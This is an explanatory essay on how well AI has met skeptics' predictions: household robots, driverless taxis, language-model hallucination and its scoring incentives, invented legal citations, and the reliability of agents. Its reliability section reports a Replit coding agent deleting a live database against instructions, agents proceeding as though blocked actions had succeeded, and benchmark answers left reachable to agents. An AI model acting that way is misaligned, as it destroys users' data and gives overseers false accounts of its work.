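Most of the training data comes from people steering robots through the tasks. Some policies then improve through practice. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a version of its policy that uses reinforcement learning to become faster and more successful on real tasks, and in March 2026 it added memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. To get dependable results, developers still usually fine-tune a policy for each job. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data for this fine-tuning.

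### Chores in thirty rented homes

Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in three homes outside its training data, with ten trials of each task. The tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink, took two to five minutes. The robots succeeded consistently, but the scoring gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. In a further experiment in mock homes, a model trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves.

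In September 2026 Figure ran a stricter test of its Helix 2.5 model. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels without remote control. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind trials (56%). Tidying counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. A model with the same design and chore data but no pretraining on Index succeeded 9% of the time.

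This is the best evidence so far that robots can work in places they have never seen, but only the homes and objects were new. The robots had trained on the same three chores elsewhere. The chores were also short. In Figure's video, tidying a room took about a minute and a half and folding four towels more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

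If tidying succeeded at the overall rate of 56%, the robot handled each of about 14 toys correctly 96% of the time. To tidy the whole room 90% of the time, it would have to make less than a fifth as many mistakes per toy. A household that wanted all three chores done would get them only 18% of the time if failures were independent.

Papers from October 2026 add trials that compare several policies on the same tasks. *X-World* (2026) compares four on a real robot, using short tasks such as stacking a red block on a yellow one. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve humanoid policies on tasks from their training and on new ones. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tests common sense in simulation, for example whether a robot can find an object covered by another.

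| Test | Who reported it | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Developer, in a research paper | Three unseen homes, ten trials per task | Consistent success, with partial credit |
| Helix 2.5 | Developer, with four hours of video | 30 unseen homes, 420 trials | 56%, no partial credit |
| *X-World* | Developers, in a research paper | Six short tasks, 120 trials per policy | 81.7%, against 45.0% for π0.5 |
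| *LocoManiLab* | Research paper | 20 trials per familiar task, 10 per new one | 80.2% on familiar tasks and 25.2% on new ones, for the policy that did best on new ones |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Research paper | Simulation, no extra training | No policy above 30% on any task |

The fall from 80.2% to 25.2% is the clearest measure of distribution shift in robots, and it concerns new tasks, which Figure did not test. The simulated failures matter particularly for cooking, because most of what a cook needs is stored behind a door. No policy could find objects inside something else, partly because the policies make poor use of what they saw earlier.

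Robots do far better when their surroundings and materials stay the same. Rivière and Denain report that robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the results were acceptable. By contrast, they place cooking in their "early research stage". As of February 2026, no robot other than specialised appliances had made pasta or a salad, and in the most capable cooking demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

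### Who is steering?

Bookings and videos are weaker evidence than trials, because they often don't show how much of the work a person is doing. Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, but a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning appointments*). The company's chief executive has said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid (humanoid.guide, *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*).

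Other companies rely on people less, but still need them. Weave's laundry robot has a remote operator step in to make the last fold neat, according to New Atlas. In February 2026, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models commercially still had a remote intervention team, though a newer model had reduced the team's workload. The strongest claim to the contrary comes from Gatsby, a start-up whose humanoid "worked alone in the apartment for about three hours" for a paying customer, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. The robot could still have had a remote operator, and a single visit isn't enough to establish a success rate.

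Marcus's forecast for 2026 was therefore mostly right. Household humanoids are no longer "all demo", because they have paying customers, but those customers are partly paying for remote human labour.

### Driverless taxis

Marcus also correctly guaranteed in 2022 that Musk would not ship "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere without human help, that year or the next. But he doubted that systems built mainly on large amounts of data could handle rare events on the road, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has gone a long way towards proving him wrong.

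Waymo's service was open to riders in 14 cities by September 2026, and in October the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to count 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September.

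Waymo reports that over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious one. It puts the first difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. The record on deaths is less certain because American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million, which is too few for a firm comparison.

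Waymo's cars get two kinds of help that a robot in a stranger's home lacks or shouldn't need. They drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). They can also stop and get help from remote staff, which happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter. Hubbard puts this at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, including miles with no passenger. For an average ride of 4.25 miles, that is about one ride in 50 if the stops are evenly spread. The safety figures therefore measure how cars, maps and staff perform together, and are little evidence of what a network could do alone on an unmapped road.

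The taxis refute the claim that AI can't do useful physical work among the public, but they do little to refute the kitchen prediction. Marcus argued in the same letter that homes are much harder than roads, because engineers build roads to similar standards everywhere while every home is different. A car that can't interpret a situation can also usually limit the damage by stopping, but stopping halfway through frying an egg ruins the egg.

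### Physics in video models

Some developers hope that models trained on video will learn to predict what happens when a robot pushes or tips something, which would help the robot plan. LeCun's example of the object on the moving table was about whether models can learn such things from text. Describing in words what happens to the object is easier than predicting where a sliding cup will end up.

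*PhysVista* (2026) tests whether models that watch video, rather than generate it, can identify the state of objects, reason about how they move and judge whether an event is physically plausible. It uses both real and AI-generated clips. The models were good at recognising what was in a scene, but their understanding of the physics was incomplete. *X-World* is more direct evidence about robots. It transfers what a video model has learned to a policy, which then did better than π0.5 on all six real tasks. Those tasks involved blocks, bowls and drawers, so they don't show whether a video model can predict how a sauce thickens.

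### Fifty homes and ten chores

A convincing test of household robots would use 50 occupied homes that the developer had never entered or filmed. One type of robot, with its weights fixed before the first visit, would attempt ten chores in each home: cook a pasta dish, make a salad, make a sandwich, load the dishwasher, wipe down the kitchen, fold a basket of laundry, make a bed, tidy a living room, take out the rubbish and water the plants. The residents would choose the recipes and explain where things go, as they would to a new cleaner. The robot could take up to five times as long as a person, unless the delay would spoil the food.

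Nobody would steer the robot or step in, and a call for remote help would count as a failure. The robot would overturn the claim by completing at least 450 of the 500 chores, including at least 40 of the 50 attempts at each kind, without injuring anyone or seriously damaging a home. Rivière and Denain think that reliability above 90% on laundry and cleaning would open a large consumer market even if each robot cost about $20,000. Hired cleaners and cooks should do the same chores in the same homes, and if they completed fewer than 450, the robot's target should drop to the number they completed.

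The results on the three cooking chores alone would settle Marcus's kitchen prediction. If a robot passed the other seven chores but failed at cooking, the household claim would hold only for the kitchen.

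## Answers free of invented facts

Language models still hallucinate, though the best ones now state falsehoods as fact much less often. The older claim was that they always would. A 2024 headline in Scientific American read "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and Marcus told Hoffmann that you can't instruct a language model not to hallucinate and expect it to obey reliably. Hallucination is avoidable in principle, because a model can decline to answer. A narrower claim still holds: no model both answers most hard factual questions and rarely makes errors. Errors are hardest to avoid where few sources cover the subject.

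### Recognising a true statement

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful explanation of why models invent facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

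Their argument compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. In the judging task, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can do this task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The share of false statements the model writes then satisfies

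$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of true statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. A model with a small $\delta$ is calibrated in this sense. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because any gap means that the model could still reduce its loss.

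The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging test, while the model generates any false statement it accepts with probability above $1/|E|$. Rejecting true statements also leads the model to generate false ones. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training text does, but the true ones among them can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest goes to false statements.

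Suppose the training text never mentions a particular person's birthday and the model has to name a date. The model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its judging error is 1/2. Since $\delta$ is zero here, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

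### Birthdays that appear once

To turn this into a rate for a whole kind of fact, we need to know how often a fact will be missing from the model's training text. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If the training text states 1,000 birthdays and 200 of them appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will give birthdays that the text left out. A calibrated model that has only been through pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

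The full bound, for $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts that appear once, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to a single question, 364 for a birthday. The third term takes away about 12 percentage points when $N$ is a million and 0.2 points when it is ten billion. An earlier proof, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, covered neither questions from users nor the answer "I don't know". The new one covers both.

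The result is about base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages, and it needs them to be calibrated. It doesn't show that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never does: it has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system escapes the bound because its output looks nothing like the training text, so its $\delta$ is large. (This is not the everyday meaning of calibration, in which someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A chatbot can lose the first kind and keep the second.)

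### What a wrong answer costs

Later training is supposed to remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the ones that remain on how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, but it ranks higher on accuracy alone because it got 24% right.

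The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$:

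| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the small GPT-5 scores −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −51, so a model that declined every question would beat both.

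The Nature version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. Each of four leading models of the time answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions but also right answers from 71% to 61%, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank the safer version lower. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

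All four models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, so they do respond to an instruction not to guess, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better to decline everything. Marcus's remark to Hoffmann is therefore about half right.

The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage one useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that these scores are the main reason models guess, because developers also want to please customers, who probably dislike a chatbot that keeps declining to answer.

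### Hard questions from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a prominent test from Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. It asks hard questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, and the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. At the start of November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores.

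The published figures are enough to work out how two of the leaders got there:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 36% | 10% |
| Score | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points | about 45 | about 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of full answers | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but Carbon is the better choice for a user who can't check the answers. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family as Carbon, is even more cautious. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time. But its overall score is at most 46, so it answers at most about 48% of questions correctly.

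Artificial Analysis calls that 4% the "hallucination rate", which is misleading because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right. When The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5's rate had risen by 14 points to 50%, it meant that the model guessed wrongly on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model that knows little can still get a very low rate if it admits when it doesn't know. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, from the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

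There is little sign that developers trained on the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### When the model can search

Search should help most with facts that appear only once in the training text, because a model can read the page that has them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably by searching. But Kalai and colleagues point out that models still have an incentive to guess when search finds nothing useful, and that search doesn't help with other kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, for example, failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", an error that searching the web wouldn't correct.

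Professional tools that search real documents still produce invented facts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found a hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for leading AI legal research tools. Those tools are older than the models in the table, and today's are probably better. There appears to be no equally careful figure for the newest models with search, although most people now use them that way.

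### Cases that never existed

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, went through the 1,492 American ones. People representing themselves account for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

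The list shows that the problem is common, but not how common, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI and get right. The growth could come from wider use and more suspicious judges even if models were improving. The list also rarely shows which model produced the errors. Court records name a tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases, and about half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model.

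Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for checking it, even when a model invented the cases it cites. That seems fair for lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

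People without lawyers are less to blame. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. The tools' developers also deserve some blame, since software that can write a citation could look it up before showing it.

Invented citations are also an awkward case for the theory. Published work usually appears in many places, so only a small share should appear just once in training text, yet false references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to neural networks storing titles less well than databases do. If they are right, a lack of mentions in the training text isn't the cause, and automatic lookup should remove most of these errors. Someone still has to read the cases cited in a legal brief, because lookup won't catch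 a real case cited for a point the judges never made.

### Eight mistakes in 1,600 answers

A test of the remaining claim needs to measure both the error rate and the answer rate, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. The error rate has to be low. Carbon's error rate on hard questions is 7%. If each of twenty citations in a brief had that chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the brief would have a 77% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. At a 1% error rate, the chance would still be 18%.

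Specialists in ten fields could write 2,500 questions after a model's release and keep them private. A patient researcher could find the answers to 2,000 of them, but half of those answers would appear in only one source, such as a local newspaper or a court file. Nobody could find answers to the other 500. The model could search the web, and an answer would count as wrong if any statement in it was false.

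The model would overturn the claim if it answered at least 1,600 of the 2,000 answerable questions and gave no more than eight wrong answers across all 2,500. Eight in 1,600 is 0.5%, so the true error rate would very probably be below 1%. Reference librarians should take the same test, with a day for each question. If they answered fewer questions or made more mistakes, their results should become the target.

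## The same result every time

No AI system gets nearly all of a broad set of ordinary office tasks right on every attempt. In a 2026 test of 507 business tasks, the best model was right every time on fewer than half. Average scores don't show this kind of inconsistency, such as an AI customer-service agent refunding one passenger and refusing another with an identical claim. Critics have long made the broader claim that language models can't be made dependable. Yann LeCun offered a formula that seemed to prove it, but the proof fails.

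### LeCun's exponent

Language models write one token at a time, and LeCun's worry is that any token can take an answer off every path that leads to a correct one. If this happens with probability $e$ at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that an answer of $n$ steps is correct is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from LeCun's slides and its condition, "assuming independence of errors". In posts copied on the notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He proposed that models stop generating text token by token.

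The formula gives very different results if the system can notice and repair its errors. The last column assumes that it repairs 90% of them:

| Error rate per step | Steps | No repair | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making one tenth as many, so the system can go about ten times as far before it fails. The success rate still falls as the task gets longer, because the formula treats every unrepaired error as final. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing this formula with a model in which the system can recover later. Suppose it goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 20% at each step. In the long run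 it is on track $0.20/(0.20+0.01)$, or 95%, of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million.

Errors also aren't spread evenly. If a model makes no errors on the easier half of tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%. But it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% expected if errors were spread evenly. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he spoke to Lex Fridman in 2024, and that Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

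Agents have since shown that a model can recover from its errors. Claude Opus 4.7 got through about 112,000 steps of Pokémon Red. To have an even chance of doing that without correcting a mistake, it would have had to make no more than about six errors per million steps. It got through because a player who takes a wrong turn in Pokémon can usually walk back.

The formula therefore describes systems that can't detect their own mistakes, and it remains a fair warning about such systems. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a more careful version, in which every task has a ceiling set by how much the available context reveals about the right output. How fast reliability falls with length depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated. More context can remove part of the limit, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task, which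 would also limit a person with the same information.

### Four kinds of unreliability

The most thorough framework for measuring reliability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers treat reliability as several properties rather than an average. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked each model how confident it was.

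These are the ranges across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which holds the updated results. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Property | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same outcome on each run? | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | How much of its accuracy survives a paraphrase? | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | How much survives when tools fail? | 0.81 to 1.00 |
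| Predictability | Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Safety | On what share of tasks does it break no rule? | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The consistency score for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which gets 16.7% of tasks right, scores 0.80 for this reason. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy score.

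The preprint used a faulty formula that scored a task zero unless every run had the same result. Its range of 30% to 75% therefore made agents look less consistent than they were. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that range to a wider audience in *New Paper*. Princeton has also closed three routes agents could use to find the GAIA answers, including a file in the agent's own working directory.

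Predictability matters because a user can work around failures that the agent flags. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is well calibrated, but it gives no clue about which answers to check. Recent models have become much better calibrated, but telling their successes from their failures is harder for them. The score in the table is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.54.

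One severe failure can outweigh an agent's otherwise good record. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite being told not to. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the problem with an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. Newer models break far fewer rules, and in the airline tasks most of the remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds.

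Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They acknowledge that reliability could be improving more slowly than accuracy and still be improving quickly. If their trend continued in a straight line, it would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last.

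That expectation is sensible, but it doesn't imply a long wait. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the curve METR fits to its time horizons implies that an agent's odds of failing a task of fixed length would fall tenfold in roughly 17 months. The curve is least certain at very high success rates, so this is only a guide to the pace.

### Passing every time

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

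$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs and $k = 3$, four of the ten possible groups are free of failures, so the estimate is 40%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. One might always succeed on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 40, while another might have a 60% chance on every task. Both average 60%, but the first has a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) of 60% and the second has 1.7%. A company could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but it couldn't rely on the second agent for any of them.

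Real agents fall somewhere in between:

| Test | Model | Average | Succeeds every time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks (2024) | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% | 8 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 3 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% | 3 |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 20 |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 20 |
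| Thinkingbox | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |

The GPT-4o figures come from *Beyond pass@1* (2026), and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers 555 tasks in customer-records software. Thinkingbox, from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), has 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and office support. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks to change a booking without giving all the details. The agent has to ask for the missing details, follow several pages of company policy and update the right record without changing any others. A program then checks the state of the database, so a confident closing message doesn't count toward the score.

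Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would have done so on about 0.03% of them. Its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests.

GPT-5.4's average score is seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but Astra passes every time on about 50% more tasks. Astra keeps 80% of its average score when it has to succeed 20 times in a row, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 and 31% for Kimi K3. This result weakens the Princeton finding a little, because the newest OpenAI model that Rabanser and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5. Astra was also more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code. It earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on only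 36.

A single run of a benchmark can mislead buyers. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each of 87 tasks five times. Of the 24 tasks solved at least once, only 12 were solved every time, and a leaderboard based on one run could have counted any of the 24 as solved.

Results also vary on tasks that call for judgment. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse simulated financial data and decide whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who commissioned only one analysis would not see this variation.

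The best models can already be perfectly consistent on narrow tasks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents copied technical values out of component datasheets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 right in every repeat. The test was small, but it shows that a language model's results don't have to vary on every task.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation people notice is deliberate. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Users can't change the temperature on many reasoning models.

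The same prompt can still produce different outputs at temperature 0, because computers round numbers and the order of additions therefore affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the effect to server load. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which token comes next when two are almost tied, and all the text after that may change.

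The company asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

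Engineers can remove randomness from sampling and arithmetic if they accept slower service. This doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, since a deterministic agent that miscalculates a refund will miscalculate it every time. The output is also guaranteed to repeat only when the input is exactly the same. An agent's input includes the customer's wording, the date and whatever its tools return, so two real requests are almost never identical.

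The variation that engineering hasn't removed comes from changes in wording. An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, but agents on Princeton's tracker lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when requests were paraphrased. The losses were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks. A slightly different reading of an open research question can lead an agent to run a different search, while an airline booking allows only a few valid actions. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

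The Princeton team found that agents coped well with broken tools, yet Li and colleagues attribute 96% of Opus 5's failures on Thinkingbox to tool use. The two findings concern different problems. The Princeton team mostly simulated faults such as time-outs, which an agent can fix by trying again. The Thinkingbox category includes searches that find nothing and actions that company rules block, which require the agent to change its plan. Some agents instead carried on as though the action had worked.

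### Compared with clerks and aircraft

People make mistakes too, on about 4% of items in both Lake's handwriting task and the visual exam for active observers. But none of the tests that report pass^k appears to include results for people repeating the same tasks, so nobody knows whether an experienced clerk would pass all 20 attempts on 95% of the Thinkingbox tasks or on 60%. Without that figure, it is unfair to call agents less reliable than the staff they might replace.

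Safety engineering sets a far higher standard. American aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the strictest level of a widely used industrial standard requires the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues think agents working unattended in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

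Showing that a system is that good takes many trials. If an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure. Classical reliability engineering also assumes a known range of conditions and an agreed definition of failure, and Rabanser and colleagues admit that agents have neither. Their metrics are a practical substitute, and other fields have begun to adopt them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them, and advises firms to set a minimum score for each metric before testing and not to combine the scores into one number.

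Most uses don't need the same result every time. When a programmer reads an assistant's suggestion before accepting it, an inconsistent suggestion wastes a few seconds. The same error rate is unacceptable in a system that issues refunds overnight with no one checking.

### Votes, checks and second opinions

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and the same methods should work for agents. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies will be right 97.2% of the time, and a vote of five will be right 99.1% of the time.

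However, copies of one model aren't independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs can share a prompt, stored data or a hard task, and that its formulas for repeated success don't hold when they do. Suppose the 90% agent always fails on 8% of tasks and does very well on the rest. A majority vote over three runs then raises its success rate only to 91.9%. Using models from different companies may not help much either. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that retries tend to repeat the same wrong answer and that rival laboratories' models fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding problems that more computing won't fix.

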